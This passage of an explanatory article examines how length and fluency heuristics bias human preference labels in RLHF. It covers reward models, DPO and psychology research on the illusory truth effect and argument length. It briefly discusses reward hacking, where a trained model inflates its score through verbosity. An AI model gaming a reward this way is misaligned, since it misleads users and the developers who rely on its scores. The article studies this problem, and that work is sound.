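# Fluency and Length Heuristics as a Source of Bias in Human and Learned Preference Judgments

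## How preference labels are collected and used in training

Fluency and length heuristics are mental shortcuts in which a reader judges whether a text is accurate or useful by how smoothly it reads and how long it is, without examining its claims. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. If those people judge by length and polish, a model trained on their judgments may learn to produce long, polished responses.

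Suppose a prompt asks when Canada adopted its maple leaf flag. One response says, "Canada adopted it on 15 February 1965." The other says, "Canada officially adopted its iconic maple leaf flag on 1 July 1967, as the country celebrated the centennial of Confederation. The new flag replaced the Canadian Red Ensign after a long and often heated parliamentary debate, and its eleven-pointed red leaf has since become one of the most recognizable national symbols in the world." The short response is correct. The long one gives the wrong date, but the error is plausible because 1967 was the centennial and most of the other details are true. An annotator could find the right date with a half-minute web search, but one who doesn't know it and has forty more pairs to label may skip the search and choose the longer response.

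### The annotation task

An annotator is a person paid or asked to judge AI responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI chose with a screening test to work on InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for later chatbots. Projects have since grown much larger. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions for a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience to judge programming ones. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workforce behind ChatGPT and Gemini as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs elsewhere and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The Communications Workers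 of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, covers working conditions that include time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics. Ordinary users also do this work, unpaid, when a chatbot shows them two responses and asks which they prefer.

Annotators usually see a conversation, two responses to its last message, and a rating scale. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the scale ran from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, with a separate option for rejecting both responses. Annotators also wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. The guidelines encouraged them to search the web and barred them from using language models. The average response is about 1,700 characters long and the average conversation before it about 2,600, so an annotator has to read roughly a thousand words for each label.

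According to *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of annotation interfaces, an annotator comparing two responses has to understand the conversation, read both responses, find the parts that correspond, go back and forth between them, and then weigh several differences to reach one verdict. Shi, Cheng and colleagues add that some crowdworkers do this carefully while others rush. Doing it properly is slow. In *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, contractors took around ten minutes on average to make a comparison, and OpenAI paid them by the hour.

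Developers could instead ask annotators to rate each response on its own, say from 1 to 5, but one person's 4 is another person's 3. Choosing between two responses avoids that problem. Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that common practice is to train on comparisons and keep ratings as extra information. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label recording which the annotator judged better. Annotators can also rank several responses at once. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. These labels are relative, so the chosen response may be wrong even though the annotator preferred it to the other.

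The labels are also noisy. Annotators agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons in *WebGPT* and 72% in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where chance agreement would be 50%. People don't fully agree with themselves either. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated their comparisons after three days, they favored the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample was small (75 comparisons), and the task concerned personal preference more than accuracy. Still, the results suggest how a cue, an easily noticed feature such as length, could tip the choice when two responses seem close.

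### Turning choices into scores

The usual way to turn choices into numbers is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each response a score, r. The probability that a judge picks response A over response B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. (This 73% is not the agreement rate above: two annotators who each pick A with probability 0.73, independently, agree only about 61% of the time.) Nothing but the difference counts. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so a score on its own doesn't measure accuracy or anything else.

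A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give any response such a score. Developers usually start from a language model and attach a small layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, the reward model scores both responses, and the formula turns the gap into a probability for the choice that the annotator actually made. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

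$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and adds that the score represents whatever aspects of the response the annotator used to judge it.

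In the flag example, suppose the annotator picks the long response. The loss doesn't include the reason for the choice, so training can reduce it by raising the score for parliamentary history, the word "iconic", length, or the date 1 July 1967. One pair isn't enough to determine which of these features the annotator preferred. Over tens of thousands of pairs, training favors the features that repeatedly appear in chosen responses. Length can affect the score in every pair because every response has one, while the date of the Canadian flag may come up only once.

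### Training against the scores

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This process repeats with other prompts and doesn't require a person to read the responses. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts at this stage.

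Left alone, the policy could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy, and π_ref is the policy at the start of training. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. A large β keeps the policy close to π_ref.

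How strongly the penalty restrains the policy depends on β. In the objective's exact solution, which Lambert derives, the policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A score lead of 1 therefore multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A 73-to-27 preference among annotators can thus become a near certainty in the policy. Training runs may not reach the exact solution, but they push the policy toward it.

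Best-of-n selection uses the reward model without changing the policy. The policy generates n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A related method, rejection sampling, then trains the policy on the highest-scoring responses, typically chosen from 10 to 30 or more per prompt. In both methods, if the reward model favors long answers, the longer candidates tend to be selected.

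Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. It turns the exact solution around and writes the score gap between responses A and B in terms of the policy:

$$r_A - r_B = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]$$

Here π(A) is the probability that the policy gives to response A. The rescaling factor depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Developers put this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. In effect, each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting policy. The reward is now implicit in the policy, and a cue in the labels reaches the policy without passing through a separate scoring model.

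### Where people still do the judging

Rewards can also come from sources other than human labels. An AI judge is a language model that compares or rates responses in place of a person. Its labels are far cheaper, at less than a cent each by Lambert's estimate, compared with a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars, for a human preference label. For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without preference labels and reward a response if its final answer is correct or its code passes tests. For some tasks without such a test, an AI judge can check the response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one particular prompt, such as "names exactly five artifacts". These approaches can also be combined. The method in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds together rubric scores, an overall quality score and the results of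 checks run by code.

People still label preferences where correctness is hard to check or models are not yet reliable. Wang and colleagues give an engaging story as an example, and note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) refers to agencies managing upwards of 10,000 contractors. Some contractors had reportedly been passing the work to AI tools, so a label recorded as human may have come from an AI tool. The exact balance of human and AI labels at the leading laboratories is not public. Lambert says that these laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. The claim that human labels are low in bias is open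 to question here, since he also lists verbosity among the biases that preference data can pass on to a model.

### The argument in four steps

The worry raised by the flag example depends on four claims. Each needs its own evidence, because any of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. People use the cues. An annotator short of time or knowledge goes by length, detail and smoothness, perhaps because of processing fluency, the felt ease with which a reader takes in a statement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. The claim fails if annotators do check the facts when the job requires it, or if the effects that psychologists find in the laboratory are too weak to decide between two real responses.

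2. Their labels carry the cues. Pooling several annotators removes errors that point in different directions, and in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* a majority vote of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. It does nothing about a lean that the annotators share. If each of three has a 60% chance of picking the wrong flag answer, the majority picks it 65% of the time. The claim fails if individual leanings cancel out. It also fails if the longer responses in the data are simply better, because length bias means a preference for length beyond what the useful content warrants.

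3. Reward models over-weight the cues. Copying the annotators would not be enough; the reward model has to lean on the cues harder than they did. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested responses rewritten to exaggerate one of five features, among them length and jargon. On average the features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. That supports this claim, but it is awkward for the idea that people use the cues, since the people in the test mildly disfavored them. The claim fails if reward models merely match the annotators, or pick up enough about content to discount the cues.

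4. Training exploits the cues. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already warned that training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labeling process. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, count verbosity as a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without raising the quality that the score was meant to track. For that to happen, adding words must be an easier route to a high score than getting the answer right. The claim fails if the KL penalty keeps the policy close enough to its starting point, or if checkable rewards make the wrong date cost more than the extra sentences earn.

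## Why easily processed statements seem true

People tend to believe a statement more when they have seen it before. The usual explanation is processing fluency, meaning that repetition makes a statement easier to process and readers mistake that ease for a sign of truth. If that explanation is right, anything else that makes a response easy to read should also make it more credible, and an annotator could believe a false claim they had never seen before. Fifty years of experiments support the effect of repetition well, but there is much less support for the general claim about ease, which matters more for annotation.

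### What processing fluency is

Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, distinguishes perceptual fluency, the ease of making out the words, from conceptual fluency, the ease of grasping what they mean. Pale print or an unfamiliar accent lowers perceptual fluency, while a complicated message or a topic the reader knows nothing about lowers conceptual fluency.

Text fluency is a property of the writing, while processing fluency also depends on the reader. A smooth, grammatical paragraph about heart valves is easy for a cardiologist to read and hard for most other people, and even the cardiologist may find it hard at the end of a night shift. Ease is also different from understanding. A reader can easily read the phrase "the centennial of Confederation" without being able to say what Confederation was.

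Familiarity, the sense of having met something before, is harder to separate from ease of processing because ease can produce it by mistake. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment by Whittlesea and Williams in which participants read a list of real and invented words and later said which words they had seen. Among words that had not been on the list, participants wrongly recognized easy-to-read invented words such as HENSION more often than real words or hard-to-read strings such as STOFWUS. The real words were the easiest to read, but readers expect real words to be easy. Whittlesea and Williams concluded that unexpected ease caused the false recognition.

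People notice when something feels easy or hard to process, but they are bad at telling where the feeling came from. In one experiment that Schwarz describes, participants expected an exercise routine to be more demanding when the instructions were in a hard-to-read font, because they attributed the difficulty of reading to the exercise.

### The repetition experiments

In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and some were false, such as "The People's Republic of China was founded in 1947" (it was 1949). *That's just like, your opinion, man*, an article on repeated opinions, recounts that the participants rated statements again two and four weeks later, some repeated and some new. They gave the repeated statements higher ratings than the new ones,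 whether or not the statements were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

Most later experiments have two phases. Participants first read a list of statements, often rating how interesting each one is. They then judge whether each statement in a second list is true. The second list mixes statements from the first with new ones. Researchers usually pick statements that few people can check from memory.

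Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They measured the effect as Hedges' g, the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements in standard deviations. The uncorrected average was 0.57 (reported in their supplement). Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished. An earlier review had found significant results in 96% of studies, a suspiciously high rate. Correcting for the small-study pattern lowered the average to 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). At that size, one participant's average rating for repeated statements would be higher than another participant's average for new ones about 60% of the time.

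The correction is approximate, and Ye and colleagues caution that it works less well when studies differ as much as these do. They also had some concerns about bias in 139 of the 182 studies, mostly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. It is somewhat reassuring that the remaining 43 studies didn't produce significantly different effects. The effect is small but very unlikely to be an artifact.

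It also varies a good deal with the conditions. These are averages that Ye and colleagues report for groups of studies:

| Condition | Effect (g) | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| First task: only reading or listening | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| First task: an unrelated rating | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
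| First task: judging truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| No sign of truth or falsehood at first reading | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| A sign at first reading that the statement is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| Final judgment within 5 seconds | 0.42 | 0.19 to 0.64 | 29 |
| Final judgment at the participant's own pace | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 314 |

The groups also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from the table what caused the differences. Still, the effect nearly disappears when people have to judge truth the first time they see a statement. Rushing the final judgment seems to make little difference, which casts doubt on the idea that rushed annotators must be more gullible. People also rely on better cues than ease when they have them. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, found that people rated true news as more accurate than false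 news by 1.12 standard deviations, several times the effect of repeating a headline.

### The color-contrast experiments

Repetition makes a statement easier to read, but it also leaves a memory of what the statement was about. To find out whether ease alone is enough to make a statement seem true, researchers need to change how easy it is to read and keep everything else the same.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, used color to vary how easy statements were to read. They gave 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict,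 and the easy ones significantly more often. The difference was only about d = 0.13 (d, like g, is measured in standard deviations), roughly a third of the corrected effect of repetition.

Other experiments with color contrast found much larger effects. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) found d = 0.51 in an experiment on unexpected switches from pale statements to clear ones. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) reported effects above 1. This wide range suggests that the result depends heavily on the set-up, or that some estimates are wrong.

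In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tried to reproduce the finding by Hansen and colleagues in two online studies, one preregistered. They varied how many pale or clear statements came in a row, and in one condition they had participants calibrate their screens first. Neither the contrast nor the sudden switches changed how true the statements seemed. Participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast had affected reading as intended. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the contrast effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

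Participants read faster, so the colors did make the statements easier to process, but judgments of truth did not change. This makes the failure to replicate more informative than most. The fluency explanation could still be right, because reading speed is not the same as felt ease, and participants may have sped up without noticing any difference. But an effect that was initially 0.13 and then did not reappear is a weak basis for predicting how annotators will judge a whole page of text.

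### Three explanations

Schwarz explains the link between ease and truth as an inference. A reader notices that a statement was easy to process but can't tell from the feeling alone whether the cause was the wording, the font, a good night's sleep or something else. When deciding whether the statement is true, the reader draws on a lay theory that things are easy to process when they fit with what one already knows, and concludes that the statement probably fits. If asked whether the statement was on an earlier list, the same reader might instead use the theory that familiar things are easy to process, and conclude that it was. On this account, any source of ease should make a statement seem true, unless the reader sees that the source is irrelevant or has better evidence.

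Unkelbach argues that people learn to associate ease with truth because the two tend to go together in ordinary life. If so, training should be able to reverse the association. Participants in his study judged simple statements and learned after each one whether they had been right. True statements such as "A day has 24 hours" appeared in pale, hard-to-read colors, and false ones such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold" appeared in strong, easy-to-read colors. When the participants then judged obscure claims, for instance about how cactuses reproduce, they called the pale ones true more often. Participants who had learned from colors that ease means falsehood also judged repeated statements less likely to be true, which suggests that ease from color and ease from repetition feel alike.

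Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), by contrast, varied color and repetition separately within the same test and found that the reversal participants had learned from color did not carry over to repetition. Participants were also harder to train out of trusting repetition than out of trusting clear print. Perhaps people can tell the two kinds of ease apart when they meet both at once. If so, ease from good writing may not have the same effect as ease from repetition.

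*A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect* (Unkelbach and Rom, 2017) explains why repeated statements seem true without appealing to a feeling of ease. It proposes that people judge a statement by how many references its elements have in memory and how well those references fit together. Reading "Osorno is in Chile" once links Osorno with Chile in memory, so the link already exists at the second reading. The theory predicts that a new statement can also seem truer if it shares references with earlier ones, and Unkelbach and Rom found this in their fourth experiment. In their fifth, they created conditions under which the theory predicts that repetition will have no effect.

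The theories make different predictions about the flag example. If felt ease makes a statement seem true, the polish of the long response gives its false date some credibility. If references in memory do, the date seems credible because anyone who knows some Canadian history correctly associates "1967", "centennial" and "Confederation" with one another. A clumsy sentence with the same three elements would then be nearly as convincing.

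More than one process may be involved. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, fitted a diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. Repetition shortened reading times and biased participants towards answering "true" from the start. It also made evidence build up faster, but only when the analysis included reading time. Ye and colleagues warn against using their comparisons to choose between the theories, because the features they could code don't match the points on which the theories disagree.

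### When ease is a good guide

Trusting ease may be quite sensible. Reber and Unkelbach defend it with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{fluent}) = \frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})\,P(\text{true}) + P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{false})\,P(\text{false})}$$

They consider only statements a person has encountered before, and assume that encountering a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false. The two fluency terms are then equal and cancel, leaving P(true), the share of true statements among those the person has encountered. If that share is above one half, a fluent statement is more likely to be true than false.

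Most statements a person encounters are probably true, because people mostly say what they believe. The Great Pyramid also has only one true height and countless possible false ones, so the true figure should turn up more often than any particular false one. Suppose that 90% of the statements a person has encountered are true, and that the person calls 60% of them true because they feel easy to process, close to the 59% that Unkelbach and Stahl found in an experiment. The person will be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, which is better than guessing. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, a preprint with a formal model of repetition, similarly concludes that believing repeated statements more makes beliefs more accurate if the source is credible but sometimes makes mistakes.

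The defense of using fluency as a sign of truth fails if most of what a person has read or heard is false, as with someone who reads mainly propaganda. It also helps an annotator much less than it seems to. If true and false statements are equally fluent, an annotator can't tell which of two responses is right by how easy they are to read. Both may have a 90% chance of being correct, and choosing the easier one is no better than chance.

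Fluency, or ease of processing, helps people choose between statements only if it is more common among true statements than false ones. Reber and Unkelbach report a reviewer's example. Suppose that one in a thousand of all possible statements is true, and that a true statement has a 1 in 3 chance of being fluent while a false one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. A fluent statement is then true about a quarter of the time. It is still probably false, but it is far more likely to be true than a statement that isn't fluent.

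People find statements they know to be true easier to read than statements they know to be false, but the difference disappears when they don't know which is which. Ease seems to follow what the reader already believes, so it is a doubtful guide to truth when the reader most needs one. A language model further weakens the connection between ease and truth, since it can write "1 July 1967" as smoothly as "15 February 1965".

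### Whether knowledge protects the reader

Early researchers assumed that repetition could only sway people who didn't know the answer. In 2015 Fazio and colleagues tested this and found that repetition also raised belief in false statements that participants had the knowledge to reject. They explained the result with a model in which ease comes first. With probability F, the reader goes by ease and answers "true". Otherwise the reader searches memory and finds the answer with probability K, and if that fails, guesses "true" with probability G. The chance of accepting a false statement is

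$$P_{\text{ease first}} = F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

The rival model puts the memory search first, so that ease matters only when the search fails:

$$P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,G]$$

For someone who knows the subject, the effect of repetition depends heavily on whether ease or knowledge comes first. Suppose the chance of retrieving the relevant knowledge (K) is 0.95, the chance of guessing "true" (G) is 0.5, and repetition raises the chance of relying on ease (F) from 0.1 to 0.2. If ease comes first, the chance of accepting a falsehood rises from 12% to 22%. If knowledge comes first, it rises from 2.8% to 3.0%.

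Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. In the original knowledge-first model, many combinations of F and G produced identical predictions, so the data could not determine either value. The 2025 paper fixed this problem and also allowed knowledge to be harder to use against a false statement than in support of a true one. The two models then fitted seven existing datasets about equally well, so the older data could not show which was better.

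Two new experiments favored the knowledge-first model over its rival. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods. Repetition raised belief in all three types, by d = 0.37, 0.25 and 0.17 respectively, and only the knowledge-first model fitted this pattern. In the second, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. For example, a useful hint for "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine" was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Useful hints made the students much better at telling true from false, but the effect of repetition stayed about the same. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, but this time it also failed to fit some of the data.

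So knowledge seems to reduce the effect of fluency but not eliminate it. An annotator who knows that the flag dates from 1965 will probably reject the long response however well it reads. That is a reason to hire specialists, but a specialist in constitutional law may know nothing about flags, and few annotators know every fact in a response of several hundred words.

### The problem of jargon

If easily processed statements seem more true, jargon should make a text less convincing, because technical words are harder to read than plain ones. Yet *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reported that most of the undergraduates surveyed admitted to choosing complicated words to seem intelligent. In three experiments, readers judged authors to be less intelligent when the text used needlessly long words, partly because it was harder to read.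 A hard-to-read font had a similar effect. But when the difficulty had an obvious and irrelevant cause, readers overcorrected and judged the author more favorably.

Oppenheimer's study is good evidence that difficulty can count against a writer, but it doesn't show that jargon always does. His readers were judging intelligence, not whether a claim was true. Readers may also expect a technical term like "stenosis" in an answer about heart valves and take it as a sign of training, which is unlikely with a pompous synonym in an essay.

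In Schwarz's account, the same feeling of difficulty can lead readers to opposite conclusions, depending on their lay theories. A reader who thinks good writers are clear will rate a difficult text lower, while one who thinks the writer has mastered a difficult subject will rate it higher. Because the account allows both outcomes, it can't predict by itself which will occur. To test it, researchers would have to establish in advance which theory a reader will use, and measure felt difficulty separately from the final rating.

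Another, simpler possibility is that readers associate technical words with experts and so trust the text more, despite the effort of reading it. An experiment could separate this from the effect of difficulty by comparing technical terms with equally difficult words that have no link to expertise. If only the technical terms increased trust, fluency would not be the reason.

### From one-line trivia to page-long answers

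The effect of repetition is the best-supported finding, but annotators are usually reading a response for the first time. The effect therefore applies directly only when the claim is already familiar, such as the popular misconception that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Most errors in AI responses are probably less familiar.

For unfamiliar claims, the argument depends on ease of reading, and the evidence for that is thin. Both responses normally appear in the same font and color, and both are likely to be grammatical because language models wrote them, so there is little difference in ease to influence the choice. But Schwarz argues that people respond more to changes in ease than to a constant level, so showing two responses side by side could magnify whatever difference there is. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.38 when the same people judged both repeated and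 new statements and 0.17 when separate groups did, but only five effects came from separate groups, so the comparison can't settle this.

Annotators also have a different task from the participants in these experiments, who judged only the truth of one sentence at a time, without a search engine. An annotator gives a single verdict on a page that may contain dozens of claims, and has to decide how much one wrong date matters in an otherwise useful answer. Nearly all the studies that Ye and colleagues collected come from Europe and North America, while the annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference came from 77 countries and regions. Using the trivia results to predict how annotators will behave is therefore an extrapolation, and it is least safe for the size of the effect.

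The referential theory may transfer better than the explanation based on the feeling of ease, though this too is a guess. Unlike a single line of trivia, a long response has room to surround a false claim with true, related details, which supply the kind of coherent references that Unkelbach and Rom describe.

Fluency does not easily explain a preference for longer responses, because every added sentence is more work for the reader. Including the parliamentary debate and the eleven-pointed leaf makes the flag response slower to read than "Canada adopted it on 15 February 1965". If annotators prefer the longer version, ease of reading is unlikely to be the reason.

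## Why longer and more detailed statements seem credible

A long response takes more effort to read, but its length may also suggest that the writer has plenty of support for the claim. Psychologists have tested this idea since the early 1980s with mixed results, partly because "longer" can mean several things. A writer can spend more words on the same points, offer more arguments, add specific details or explain more. The correct flag response, "Canada adopted it on 15 February 1965", could grow in each of these ways:

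| What the writer adds | Example |
|---|---|
| More words | "It was on 15 February, in the year 1965, that Canada officially adopted it." |
| An argument | "Canadians celebrate Flag Day on 15 February." |
| A detail | "Officials raised the new flag on Parliament Hill at noon." |
| An explanation | "Prime Minister Lester Pearson wanted a distinctly Canadian flag." |

Unlike the extra words, the argument gives readers a reason to accept the date. The explanation would fit 1967 just as well, since Pearson was still prime minister then. The detail is harder to assess because a writer who gives the hour probably also knows the day, but could have invented both.

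### Heuristic and systematic processing

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two ways of judging a message. In systematic processing, people check whether the arguments support the conclusion. In heuristic processing, they pay little attention to the arguments and accept or reject the conclusion by a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right". These rules save effort but produce more mistakes. Chaiken therefore expected people to process systematically when a correct judgment matters to them or has serious consequences for others, as a juror's verdict does. She expected them to use simple rules when the stakes are low.

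To test this, Chaiken recruited 207 students to read an interview with a university administrator. The administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should switch to trimesters. He gave two or six arguments, after either praising or insulting undergraduates. Some students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, while others expected to discuss something else. Students who expected to discuss his topic agreed with him more when he gave six arguments than when he gave two, and it made no difference whether he had praised or insulted undergraduates. The other students agreed with him more when he had praised undergraduates, and the number of arguments made no difference.

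The length-implies-strength heuristic is the rule of thumb that a longer message has better support. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) suggested in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* that people learn it from experience, because strong cases tend to come with longer and more detailed arguments. Chaiken's experiment does not fit this idea well, because the students with the least reason to think hard should have relied on the rule but responded no more to six arguments than to two. Perhaps an administrator who insults students is so striking a cue that they noticed little else.

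Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, disputed that there are two kinds of processing. They argued that people use a single process, drawing conclusions from evidence, and that a speaker's expertise is evidence just as an argument is. In most experiments the cue was short and simple while the arguments were long and came later, so people who made little effort used the cue. Both theories predict that annotators short of time or knowledge will use whatever is easiest to judge. Length is one of the easiest features to judge because an annotator can see it before reading a word.

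### More arguments

The best-known evidence for the heuristic comes from an experiment Petty and Cacioppo published in 1984. Students read a case for making undergraduates at their university pass a comprehensive exam. The case contained three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak. *“Top 10” Reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) quotes examples of both. A strong argument was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating. A weak one was that examining only graduate students resembled racial discrimination. Petty and Cacioppo also varied involvement, meaning how much the issue mattered to the reader personally, by telling some students that the exam might start the next year and others that it was ten years off.

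Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!* describes a study in which students read either three or nine arguments about an exam. When the exam was ten years off, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. When it might affect the students themselves, nine strong arguments were still more persuasive than three, but nine weak ones were less persuasive. It isn't obvious whether annotators resemble the indifferent students or the interested ones, because they will rarely act on the answer themselves, but judging it correctly is their job.

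Later experiments suggest that extra arguments also affect what readers think of the person making them. Catapano, Hussein and Tormala showed 374 people either one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant, all by the same reviewer. Ten reviews made the reviewer seem more expert but also more biased, and did not make readers like the restaurant more. In another experiment, with 969 people, two reviews were enough to make the reviewer seem both more expert and more biased than one did. Most participants (84%) expected a reviewer to post only one, so even a second may have looked odd. A social media post that gave nine arguments for a coffee brand instead of three slightly improved attitudes to the brand but did not increase interest in trying it.

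Bergman, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper*, reported a similar conflict between perceived expertise and perceived intent to persuade. According to *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard*, by the communication trainer Rinaldo, they ran five experiments with more than 3,000 people. In one, 475 people read an email from a community member about a ballot measure. Nine arguments made the sender seem more expert than one argument did, but also more eager to persuade, and the two effects roughly canceled out. The nine-argument email was more persuasive when the researchers told participants to listen to experts, and the one-argument email was more persuasive when they told participants to beware of people with an agenda.

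This suspicion probably depends on whether the writer seems to want something. Rinaldo also describes a 2014 study by Shu and Carlson, in which impressions of a product improved with up to three claims, after which people became skeptical. When the source had nothing to gain, impressions kept improving. Few people would suspect a chatbot of having a stake in the date of the Canadian flag, so extra arguments could make it seem more expert without making it seem pushy, and length could be more persuasive coming from a chatbot than from a salesperson. This is only a conjecture, because participants in these experiments believed the messages came from people.

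Extra arguments can also weaken a message by lowering its average quality. Weaver and colleagues gave 34 smokers either a government agency's ten reasons to quit or only the two strongest. On a seven-point scale, the smokers who saw two reasons were more inclined to quit (5.36) than those who saw all ten (3.90). Participants who rated the reasons one by one gave the two strong ones an average of 6.61 for seriousness and the other eight 5.79. The smokers' response fits averaging these ratings, which makes the full list slightly less impressive than the short one (5.95 against 6.61), better than adding them, which makes it far more impressive (59.5 against 13.2).

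The study had only 34 smokers, and the result for inclination to quit was only just significant, so its estimate of the size of the drop is unreliable. The direction of the effect is better supported. Weaver and colleagues found a similar pattern with 107 students who read reasons to vote, and *The paradox of argument strength* reports four experiments, on topics including railroad construction and health checks, in which clearly weak arguments made a strong one less persuasive. But when Weaver and colleagues tested reasons to exercise, the longer list did worse only among students who said they enjoy thinking hard. The other students slightly favoured the longer list, though not significantly.

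People who write messages seem to expect the opposite, that giving more reasons is more persuasive. When Weaver and colleagues asked another 34 people to choose between the two anti-smoking lists as if designing a campaign, 88% chose the one with ten reasons. Catapano similarly found that 59% of 249 people thought more arguments would persuade better. An annotator who tries to predict what other readers will like, rather than report their own reaction, might therefore favor the longer response just because it is longer.

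### The same arguments in more words

Nine arguments may contain more information than three, so readers who prefer the nine aren't necessarily judging by length. Wood and colleagues came closer to isolating length by giving every reader three arguments and varying only their length.

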